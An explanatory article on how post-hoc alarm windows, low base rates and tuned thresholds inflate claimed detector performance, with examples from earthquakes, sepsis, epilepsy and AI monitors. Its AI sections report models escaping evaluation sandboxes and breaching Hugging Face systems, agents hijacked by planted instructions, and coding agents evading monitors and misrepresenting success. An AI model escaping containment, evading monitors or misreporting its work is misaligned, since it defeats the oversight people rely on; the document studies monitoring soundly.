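# Alarm windows chosen after the fact and selective reporting in the detection of rare dangerous events

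## What a detection claim says, and why rare events make it hard to check

Detectors of rare dangerous events are instruments, programs or procedures that monitor a stream of data and raise an alarm when something harmful seems to be coming or under way. Seismologists have tried to build them for large earthquakes, hospitals use them for sepsis, network administrators use them for break-ins, and AI companies now run them on their own models. People usually report a detector's quality as a count of successes, such as "the detector caught 8 of 10 events."

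Nobody can judge that sentence as it stands. It doesn't give the alarm window, the stretch of time within which an alarm and an event count as belonging together, so "caught" could mean a minute's notice or a vague alarm a month earlier. It also omits the number of alarms and how long the detector watched while nothing happened. Somebody who sounds a siren every Monday, and accepts any event in the following seven days, catches ten out of ten. Finally, it doesn't say whether the author set the rules before the events or afterwards, when all ten dates were known. That omission can do the most harm, because anyone who picks the window after seeing the data, or shows only the runs that went well, can make a worthless detector look good.

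### The terms on one timeline

Suppose a detector monitors a machine for 100 days. The *event* is the dangerous occurrence it is built to catch, here a breakdown, under a definition that an outsider could check. The *onset* is the moment an event begins, and in this example the onsets fall on days 20, 50 and 80. An *alarm* is the detector's signal, usually a score that crosses a threshold. This detector raises five alarms, on days 18, 35, 49, 60 and 82. The *alarm window* is the period after an alarm in which a breakdown must begin for the two to be matched, here three days.

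The alarms on days 18 and 49 are then *hits*, with *lead times* (the time from the alarm to the onset) of two days and one day. The breakdown on day 80 is a *miss*, and the alarms on days 35, 60 and 82 are *false alarms*. The usual measures are calculated from the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.

| Measure | Definition | On this timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or sensitivity) | share of events credited with an alarm | 2 of 3 |
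| Precision | share of alarms that belong to a real event | 2 of 5 |
| False-alarm rate | share of event-free units that raise an alarm, or false alarms per unit of time | 3 per 100 days |
| Base rate | how often the event occurs among all the cases watched | 3 in 100 days |
| Alarm fraction | share of the time that lies under an alarm | 15 of 100 days |

The alarm on day 82 may well have been a response to the breakdown on day 80, but its lead time was minus two days, and late alarms don't count under the rule. An author who decided afterwards to accept alarms up to two days late would score three out of three.

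The window can be drawn forward from the alarm, as here, or back from the event. If the length is the same, both methods pair the same alarms with the same breakdowns, but the analyst examines different stretches of data. Working forward, the analyst checks all five alarms and sees that three had no breakdown within the window. Working back from each breakdown, the analyst inspects only nine of the 100 days, and the report can easily leave out what the detector did on the other 91. A window can also come after the event starts. Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, count an event as detected if at least one alarm falls within a set time after it starts, because they want to catch events under way and consider a much later alarm useless.

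### AI monitors, and where an event begins

An AI monitor is a program or model that reads an AI system's outputs, actions or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it runs) and scores them for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, also includes the prompt and the chain of thought, the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer, in what a monitor can read. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI layers several kinds of monitor: light classifiers on the activations, then a model that reviews recent conversation and tool use, then an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher writes that the company checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

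The onsets on the invented timeline were given, but for a real event someone has to decide when it began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first escape attempts to July 9 and the breach to July 11 to 13. In October OpenAI described a simulation of the incident with an upgraded monitoring system. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The lead time is therefore about minus 30 minutes if the escape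 counts as the onset, and more than 30 hours if the breach does.

The window matters just as much in this case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI as early as June 27. That was two weeks before the breach began. The alarm counts as a hit with two weeks' notice under a one-month window, but not under a one-week window. If the June activity counts as a separate event, the alarm should be matched to that event instead.

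### Classifying, detecting and warning

A detector can classify a finished episode, detect an event under way, or warn before the event starts. A good record at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, as De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They study responses in which a language model falls into a repetitive loop and stays there until it reaches the length limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). To test for early warning, they use a window of the 256 tokens before the onset, which is the first token of the loop. They also record whether a monitor's first alarm comes before or after the onset.

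One deliberately simple monitor flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. On Apertus-8B, an open model, this rule had an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The rule flagged every looping response, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began, too late to interrupt it. A linear probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, had practically the same AUROC on the same responses, and its first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of the looping responses. Random alarms that fell on looping responses came before the loop about 25% of the time.

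On another open model, Mistral-7B, the same kind of probe flagged 99% of the looping responses, but only 26% of its first alarms came before the loop. The probe therefore detects loops on that model but gives little advance warning. The phrase "caught 99%" on its own would describe the Mistral probe, the Apertus probe and the stupid rule equally well.

Much useful work covers only finished episodes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study AI agents (systems that act through software tools such as mail or payment services) that follow instructions an attacker has planted in the text they read. Their detectors score the record of each session once, after the session has ended, so a hit means an analyst learns of the hijack too late to prevent it.

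### What a low base rate does to precision

Take 1,000,000 runs of an AI agent, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, figures that look excellent on paper, produces these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

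The detector catches 90 of the 100 dangerous runs, and 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, so a person reviewing the alarms would find one dangerous run in about every 112. Overall accuracy shows neither the share of dangerous runs caught nor the precision, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.99% of the runs.

In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

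precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect detection would raise the precision in the example only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, with detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Even a detector that flags every intrusive record needs a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother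 to react to them. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. He admitted that his numbers were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

Evaluations of AI monitors often hide the problem because bad cases are common in their test sets. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues set the attack rate at 2%, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

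*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar contrast for a detector of failed agent runs. In its pooled test set, 87% of the runs were failures and precision was about 0.97 to 0.99. At the operating point where the same detector finds 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, precision would be 0.25 if one run in twenty failed and 0.06 if one in a hundred did. A fair remedy is to report precision at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misbehaviour, does this with the formula above.

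The formula treats the false-alarm rate as fixed, but the rate depends on which harmless cases the detector is run on. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks), precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A user therefore needs a false-alarm rate measured on traffic like their own.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and reports severe cases of monitor evasion and of misrepresented success, each in around 2% of sessions. So 2% is a realistic base rate for some kinds of misconduct. The rate for a break-in at another company is probably far lower, and nobody can yet estimate it well from a handful of incidents.

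### Luck, and when the rules were set

Rarity also leaves few events to count. If 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, it takes about 100,000 runs to collect ten dangerous ones. Detecting 8 of those 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Some detectors will do well by luck, so statisticians compare a detector's record with what luck alone would produce.

A *null model* describes what the results would look like if the detector had no skill. Stuetzle and colleagues use a simple one, a "monkey" that ignores the data and raises an alarm with a fixed probability at every time step.

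The *p-value* is the chance, under the null model, of a result at least as good as the one observed. A p-value of 0.01 means that alarms with no skill would do at least this well in one trial out of a hundred. The p-value is not the chance that the detector has no skill.

That calculation assumes that nobody adjusted the rules to fit the data, so the date when the rules were fixed matters as much as the score. Earthquake researchers have the clearest terms for this, and *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines them. In a *retrospective test*, researchers compare their method with past events that they may already know, and they can fit the method to those events without noticing. In a *pseudo-prospective test*, they calibrate the method on data up to some date and forecast the period after it, which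 is also in the past. A *prospective test*, which Zhang and colleagues call the gold standard, concerns events that have not yet happened when the researchers fix every rule.

A pseudo-prospective test can be strict about keeping later data out of its forecasts. The longest experiments in *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) train on the earthquake record before 1999 and forecast 1999 to 2003. They then repeatedly move the five-year test period forward by one year and lengthen the training record by one year, until the test period is 2012 to 2016. But the people who designed the models had lived through those years and knew which large earthquakes had occurred, and cutting off the training data doesn't remove that knowledge.

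Prospective testing does remove this problem, but it takes time. From 2001, a Californian working group had scientists submit forecasts of the number of earthquakes within ranges of space, time and magnitude agreed in advance. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) credits this design with effectively ending worries about overfitting, the tuning of a model to accidents of the data at hand. An Italian experiment with the same design began on August 1, 2009 with eighteen five-year forecasts, so its results were years away. In the meantime, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested the forecasts against old catalogues to identify models that failed repeatedly. This is a sensible use of a retrospective test, because failure on past data counts against a model, but a model that passes must still be tested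 on events its makers did not know about.

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is a retrospective test on a single event. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company did the reconstruction itself, that no independent validation has been published, and that its misalignment monitors were not running during the original evaluations. Engineers who upgrade a monitor after an incident know what the incident looked like, and replaying one incident cannot supply a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI also reports a live case from September, in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to The Tribune, its monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is closer to prospective evidence because the monitors were already running. However, it is a single detection, made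 up to 15 minutes after the onset, and the number of escapes that raised no alarm is unknown.

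## How choosing the window afterwards makes chance look like skill

Suppose a detector with no skill ignores its data and raises alarms at random moments, on average once every 20 days, a rate of *r* = 0.05 alarms a day. It monitors a machine for 1,000 days, during which ten breakdowns occur, 100 days apart. The number of breakdowns it catches depends on the window, so an author who picks the window at the end can get almost any answer.

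### Widening the window

Count a breakdown as caught if at least one alarm came in the *W* days before it. To find the chance of that, cut the *W* days into a large number *n* of short slices. Each slice contains an alarm with probability *rW*/*n*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *rW*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rW*). The chance of at least one alarm is therefore

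1 − exp(−*rW*).

| Window | Expected detection rate | Expected hits out of 10 | Share of alarms that count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 22% | 2.2 | 5% |
| 10 days | 39% | 3.9 | 10% |
| 20 days | 63% | 6.3 | 20% |
| 30 days | 78% | 7.8 | 30% |
| 60 days | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The detector is the same in every row. With the 60-day window, it catches all ten breakdowns 60% of the time and at least nine of them 91% of the time. Precision, in the last column, also rises, because if breakdowns come every 100 days, an alarm has a 60% chance of a breakdown in the next 60 days. Of about 50 alarms, about 47 are false with the five-day window and only 20 with the 60-day window. Widening the window therefore produces more hits and fewer false alarms, so neither of the two usual measures gets worse.

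The alarm fraction shows that the detector's apparent skill is chance. A day lies under an alarm exactly when an alarm came in the preceding *W* days, and under the 60-day window, 95% of the days do. If the alarms have nothing to do with the events, the detector catches events in proportion to the time it covers, so the detection rate has to match this figure.

Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures use the same relation. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* uses the false-alarm rate and a 30-minute window to calculate how often a random predictor would succeed. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* applies it in reverse, calculating the alarm rate of a comparable random predictor from the share of time a patient spends under warning.

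For data that arrive in steps, Stuetzle and colleagues give the equivalent formula for their monkey, 1 − (1 − α)^*W*, where α is the chance of an alarm at each step and *W* is the number of steps in the window. With α = 0.05 and 20 steps, it gives 64%, almost the same as the figure in the table. The steps can also be tokens. A monitor that fired at random, on average once per 1,000 tokens, would "warn" of about 23% of repetitive loops within the 256-token window that De Negri and colleagues used, and of 64% within a window four times as long.

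The formula assumes that alarms are independent, but real alarms often come in bursts. A burst covers less time than the same number of scattered alarms, so it catches fewer events by luck. In a simulation by Stuetzle and colleagues, a general-purpose change detector did worse than the monkey at moderate false-alarm rates for this reason. Clustered events can have the opposite effect. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) examines an automatic rule that raises a 21-day alarm within 50 km of every earthquake above a chosen size. Because earthquakes cluster in time and place, a rule like this can score more hits than the formula predicts, even though it uses only the time and place of the last earthquake.

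### Shifting a window of fixed length

Many readers would immediately object to a 60-day window. A five-day window looks strict, but an author can still choose how long before a breakdown to place it. It could cover the five days just before the breakdown, days 5 to 10 before it, and so on up to days 25 to 30, which gives the author six lags to choose from.

At any single lag, the random detector catches each breakdown with probability 0.22. It catches five or more of the ten with probability about 0.049, just under the 0.05 threshold that many fields use for statistical significance. If an author can check all six lags and report the best, a detector with no skill will produce a "significant" result in 26% of cases. Each lag falls short of five hits with probability 0.951, and the six results are independent because the lags don't overlap and the breakdowns are far apart. All six therefore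 fall short with probability 0.951^6, or 0.74.

The best of the six lags has 3.9 hits on average, as many as a ten-day window would give. Yet the published window is still five days long, and the alarm fraction is still 22%. It is also easy to think of a mechanism afterwards, for example that a bearing might heat up 15 to 20 days before it fails and then settle for a while.

*Earthquake precursors in the light of peroxy defects theory* (Freund, Ouillon and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of magnetic anomalies before earthquakes that varied both the lead time and the length of the alarm window. The best fit was a lead of eight days with a window of one day, which the review calls "amazingly precise". How impressive that precision is depends on how many combinations were tried. If an analyst tries one-day windows at 30 different lags on random alarms, and each has a 5% chance of a significant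 result, the chance of at least one significant result is about 79%.

Particle physicists face the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect, when they search for new particles as bumps in a spectrum. Choudalakis (2018), in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BUMPHUNTER*, imagines data in 10,000 small bins. Some bin will stray far from its expected value by luck, and a test of that bin alone will return a tiny p-value. He suggests that "look in different ways effect" would be a better name, because the trials that matter are all the tests that could have led to a claim. These include tests of different lags or different signals. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) shows that anyone with enough candidate precursors will almost surely find a group that "forecasts" a given earthquake catalogue in retrospect. If each group has a 1% chance of doing well by luck,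 300 independent groups give a 95% chance of at least one success, so a successful group is less believable when there were many candidate precursors to choose from.

### An inflated rate and an understated p-value

Widening the window and shifting it distort the results in different ways. Widening inflates the detection rate. The count "ten out of ten within 60 days" is correct and sounds excellent, but the random detector would match it 60% of the time. If the author had fixed the 60-day window beforehand, the valid p-value would be 0.60. A reader who knows the alarm rate and the window can calculate this independently.

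With shifting, the rate may look modest, at five out of ten. The author does compare it with chance, but for only one of the six available lags, so the stated p-value is 0.049 and the real one is 0.26. A reader can't correct the p-value from the published window, alarm rate and alarm fraction, because all three are accurate and none shows how many windows the author could have reported. Statistical corrections for such searches exist, but they need that number or something close to it.

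A German lottery shows how misleading a p-value can be when the hypothesis is chosen after seeing the data. Hassler and Pohle (2022), in *Unlucky Number 13?*, counted the balls drawn in 4,337 games with 49 numbers. The number 13 had come up 471 times, against an expected 531. A test of whether 13 is unlucky gives a p-value of 0.0027, but they had chosen 13 because it was the rarest number in the data. In a fair lottery, anyone who tests the rarest number at the 5% level will wrongly conclude that it is unlucky 94% of the time. The proper test, which treats all 49 numbers alike, gives a p-value of 0.09.

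An author can also understate the p-value by trying several window widths and publishing only the result with the lowest p-value. With the five widths in the table, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is at most 25%. The chance is lower in practice because each wider window contains the narrower ones.

Mulargia (1997) argues in *Retrospective correlation* that earthquake researchers who look back for a positive result also optimise the parameters as they go, which biases the significance level. He estimated the bias for one specific case and showed that apparently highly significant correlations found this way may not be significant at all. Kato (2017), in *On Statistical Hypothesis Testing of Earthquake Precursory Phenomena*, adds that the problem is worst where nobody knows the physical mechanism, because researchers then have to try many sets of parameters.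 Some authors do account for the size of the search. In *Ngram-Derived Pattern Recognition for the Detection and Prediction of Epileptic Seizures*, the chance level depends on the number of signal features and electrodes used.

### Other choices with the same effect

The window is the most obvious thing to adjust, but the threshold can be adjusted too. The random detector's detection rate depends only on the product of *r* and *W*, so lowering the threshold has the same effect as widening the window. If a lower threshold raises the alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.2 a day, the detection rate within five days rises from 22% to 63%. Unlike a wider window, a lower threshold shows up in the number of alarms, which quadruples in this example.

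Crediting alarms raised after the onset also lengthens the window. If the author accepts alarms up to five days before or after the onset, the window is ten days long and the random detector scores 39%. A working detector may gain more, because a breakdown disturbs the machine and the disturbance sets off alarms.

Redefining the event can turn a false alarm into a hit. Suppose a forecaster predicts an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more, and one of magnitude 5.7 follows. If the forecaster then lowers the threshold to 5.5, the prediction counts as a hit. But earthquakes above 5.5 are about three times as common as those above 6, so every other alarm also becomes roughly three times as likely to score a hit by chance. Someone evaluating an AI monitor would make the same change by counting attempted break-ins when the original definition required a successful one.

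Enlarging the region afterwards has the same effect as extending the time window. If the prediction named a radius of 100 km and the earthquake struck 140 km away, changing the radius to 150 km turns the miss into a hit. The new circle has 2.25 times the area and, if earthquakes are spread evenly, 2.25 times the chance of containing one.

Merging alarms mostly affects precision. A detector might raise 24 alarms. Six are isolated, and each precedes a different event. The other 18 are false and come in three bursts of six. Precision is 6 out of 24, or 25%, if every alarm counts separately, and 6 out of 9, or 67%, if each burst counts as one false alarm. Merging can be reasonable, since a person may be able to dismiss a whole burst at once, and some researchers state a rule for it. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* counts an alarm that falls within the prediction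 period of another alarm of the same type as part of that alarm. Such a rule does harm when an author adopts it because the false alarms turned out to be bunched.

Some seizure predictors also stay silent for a while after each alarm, so they cannot raise another false alarm during that time. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* therefore subtracts the silent time before calculating the false alarm rate. If a predictor raises ten false alarms in 40 seizure-free hours and stays silent for an hour after each, its rate is 10/30, or 0.33 per hour, rather than 10/40, or 0.25 per hour.

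Dropping inconvenient events may be the most tempting choice, because there is nearly always a reason to do it. Suppose the random detector, with its five-day window, catches four breakdowns out of ten. The p-value is 0.16, which is weak evidence of skill. The author then notices that a sensor was faulty before three of the missed breakdowns and excludes them. The detection rate rises from 40% to 57%, four out of seven, and the p-value falls to 0.047. The sensor may really have been faulty, but the exclusion biases the result unless the author also checked the sensors before the four breakdowns that the detector caught and applied the same rule to them.

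These choices also multiply, so six lags, three thresholds and two definitions of the event make 36 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent and a detector with no skill had a 4.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass at least one 84% of the time. The analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but working out how much lower requires simulating the whole search.

### Thresholds tuned on a few events

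Nearly everyone who builds a detector chooses the threshold by looking at data, because there is often no other way to set it. With few events, this alone makes the measured detection rate too high.

Suppose a monitor has scored ten dangerous runs, and its builder sets the threshold just below the lowest score. The detection rate on those runs is 100%. If an eleventh dangerous run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so there is a 1 in 11 chance that it is the lowest and the monitor misses it. The expected detection rate on new runs is therefore 10/11, or 91%. With five original runs instead of ten, it would be 83%. If the builder instead sets the threshold just below the third-lowest of the ten scores, the detection rate is 80% on the original runs and is expected to be 73% on new ones. The rate falls even though the monitor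 has not changed, because the threshold was fitted to chance variation in the original scores.

Medical researchers have measured this bias in diagnostic tests, where the threshold is called a cut-off. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies that chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies with 40 participants reported about 90% for each, and studies with 200 participants reported about 86%.

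Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with data from real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. From it they drew 1,000 artificial studies at each of four sample sizes and selected the best cut-off for each study separately. They then compared the sensitivity at each study's own cut-off with the sensitivity at the population's best cut-off.

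| Participants per study | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Estimated specificity stayed within one point of its true value. One in ten participants was depressed, so a study of 100 people had about ten cases from which to estimate sensitivity and about 90 healthy people from which to estimate specificity. This difference is the important part of the result for rare events, because a million runs that contain ten dangerous ones give a very good estimate of the false-alarm rate but still provide only ten cases from which to estimate the detection rate.

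The chosen cut-offs are also unstable. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of the same kind with a postnatal depression questionnaire, in which the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across studies of 100 people. They also cite a review of 172 published studies of depression questionnaires, which had a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. Three quarters of those studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of these the researchers recommended using the cut-off they had found.

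An error of two to six percentage points is small compared with the effect of changing the window, which in the first table made the difference between 22% and 95%. But these studies adjusted only one number on a fixed questionnaire. A builder who tunes the threshold, the window and the merging rule on the same ten events is more able to fit chance patterns, and should expect a larger drop on new events.

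### One analysis run, and others that would have been

So far we have assumed that the author tried several windows and published the best. Many researchers can truthfully say they never did this. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that this makes less difference than those researchers think, because someone who runs only one analysis might have chosen a different one had the data come out differently.

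An engineer might plot the random detector's alarms against the time to the next breakdown. She sees a cluster of alarms 10 to 15 days before a breakdown, concludes that this must be the detector's lead time, and tests only that lag. If the cluster had been at 20 to 25 days, she would have tested that lag instead. Although she runs only one test, she has already compared all six lags by looking at the plot. Whatever the data, she picks the same lag as a colleague who tests all six and reports the best, so her chance of a false success is also 26%.

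Gelman and Loken discuss two psychology papers, published in the same journal in the same year, that used windows of time to compare women at different points of the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14, were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women on all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. According to a US government health website, the most fertile days are between 10 and 17.

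When questioned, Beall and Tracy replied that counting days 6 to 14 as fertile was standard in their field and that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed them, but the hypothesis, though chosen in advance, was loose enough to fit several different comparisons. If red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have compared their fertile days with days 17 to 25 only, as the other paper did, and that would have seemed the obvious choice.

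People who build detectors have similar freedom. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* notes that there are no common criteria for how long before a seizure the alarm should come or how long the period in which the seizure is expected should last. An author can therefore find a precedent for almost any reasonable pair of lengths, and a precedent is weak evidence that the author would have used the same lengths on other data.

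Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with data that never occurred, because the p-value is itself a statement about such data. Analyses that nobody ran can therefore count against a study, which they admit looks paradoxical. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but says that this isn't enough, for the same reason. The engineer ran only one analysis, so disclosing it wouldn't show what she would have done with different data.

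Describing the problem as cheating makes it harder to see. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, a post about a food researcher's misconduct case, Gelman (2018) worries that when people dwell on misdeeds, critics who point out an error may accuse honest people of bad intent, and honest people may decide that their work is fine because they know they didn't cheat.

Gelman and Loken say that flexibility in the analysis would matter little with large effects, large samples and small measurement errors. The random detector has about a 3 in 10 million chance of catching all ten breakdowns in one five-day window, and even with six lags to choose from, the chance stays below 1 in 500,000. If a detector with the same alarm rate caught ten out of ten within five days, a search through six lags couldn't explain it. The search is more likely to mislead when the result is something like five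 out of ten, as most results are with so few events.

### When the window found afterwards is the right one

A lead time found by searching old data may be real. For example, the bearing may indeed heat up 10 to 15 days before it fails. Researchers have to discover a lead time before they can specify it in advance, and old data are the natural place to look.

A lag found in the data may be real even if nobody predicted it, and Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, which they paraphrase as "we found what we found". A paper should report unexpected results. But the author then has to give up the p-value, because it no longer measures how often chance would produce such a result. The finding becomes a hypothesis, and its credibility depends on what else supports it. A theory that named the lag beforehand would help a great deal. The theory that Freund and colleagues defend can't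 do this for the eight-day magnetic signal, because it is compatible with signals that appear days or sometimes weeks before an earthquake, a range that includes many one-day windows.

Kato asks researchers who form a hypothesis on one set of data to test it on another before making any conclusive statement about it. Suppose the engineer fixes the lag at 10 to 15 days and waits for ten more breakdowns. If the detector has no skill, it will catch about two of them. Its chance of catching five or more is again 4.9%, and this time the figure is valid because the lag was fixed in advance. The chance that a detector with no skill passes both the search and the new test is only about 1.3%.

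A good detector can also fail the new test. If the true detection rate at that lag is 50%, the detector will catch at least five of the ten new breakdowns only 62% of the time, so one failure doesn't prove that the earlier result was due to chance. Waiting for ten more breakdowns also takes another 1,000 days, nearly three years, which helps explain why people prefer to go back to the old ones.

Even new data help little with the 60-day window, because the random detector catches 95% of breakdowns and a perfect one could do only slightly better. A perfect detector would have to catch 59 breakdowns in a row before the p-value fell below 0.05, which would take 16 years at one breakdown every 100 days.

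## Fixing the event, the window and the credit rule before looking

The random detector looked good because its author could choose the rules after seeing the results. Writing the rules down beforehand prevents this. A specification needs six entries, shown here for a hypothetical device that warns a patient of epileptic seizures using an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
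|---|---|---|
| Event and onset | a definition that an outsider can check, and the moment the event begins | a seizure on the EEG, beginning with its first unmistakable pattern |
| Latest and earliest useful alarm | the two ends of the alarm window | 5 and 35 minutes before the onset |
| Credit rule | which alarms catch which events, and what the other alarms count as | one alarm in the window catches the seizure; an alarm with no seizure in its window is false |
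| Silence after an alarm | how long the detector stays quiet, and whether that time counts as monitored | 35 minutes, not counted as monitored |
| Unit of counting | the thing on which one hit or one false alarm is counted | hits per seizure, false alarms per monitored hour |
| False-alarm budget | the highest false-alarm rate the user accepts | one a week |

### The event and its onset

Much depends on how the event is defined, as sepsis shows. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and hospitals use several definitions of it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three of these definitions on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The model, made by the hospital record software supplier Epic, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

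| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

An author who chose the definition of sepsis afterwards could report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same scores. Lead times also depend on the definition, because one that places the onset sooner after arrival leaves less time for a warning. The most flattering definition varies with the measure. Precision, for example, was highest under Sepsis-3, which Epic's model had been trained to predict.

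A broad definition supplies more events, which makes the detection rate less uncertain, while a narrow one may be closer to the harm the user fears. Either can be reasonable, and an author who can't decide can choose a main definition beforehand and report results for the others alongside it.

The definition of the event should not depend on the alarm. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. The alerts were live at the time, and they admit that an alert may have prompted some of those orders. If so, the alarm helped create the event it was credited with detecting. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by recording the scores without showing them to anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated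 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied live alerts but checked that the sepsis rate at each hospital system hadn't changed when the new model was introduced. This is weaker protection, because the old model had already been raising alerts there.

The first entry must also list which events are excluded. Epic advises users to ignore the updated model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. At the threshold they studied, the model detected 60% of the remaining cases. The excluded patients had no usable warning, so a hospital that counted them as misses would get a detection rate of about 42%.

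### The earliest and latest useful alarm

Epilepsy researchers divide the alarm window into two parts, and other fields could do the same. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, call the first part the *seizure prediction horizon*. It starts at the alarm and gives the patient time to act. The seizure must begin in the second part, the *seizure occurrence period*. With a horizon of 5 minutes and an occurrence period of 30, an alarm at 12:00 predicts a seizure between 12:05 and 12:35. If the seizure begins at 12:03, it counts as a miss and the alarm counts as false. The device may well have detected something, but the patient had too little time to use the warning.

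Both lengths should follow from what the user will do with the alarm. The shortest acceptable horizon is the time needed to act, which may be only a few seconds for an implanted device that stimulates the brain but is at least tens of seconds for somebody who has to get out of a swimming pool. The longest acceptable occurrence period depends on how long the action can last. A drug has to work throughout the period, with a growing risk of side effects, and a patient told to expect a seizure at any moment becomes more anxious as the wait goes on. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* limits the period to 55 minutes because patients often prefer periods of less than an hour.

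None of these considerations depends on the detector's results, so an author who uses them to choose the window can't gradually shift it to make the detector look better. The detection rate also becomes easier to interpret, because it is then the share of seizures for which the patient would have had time to act.

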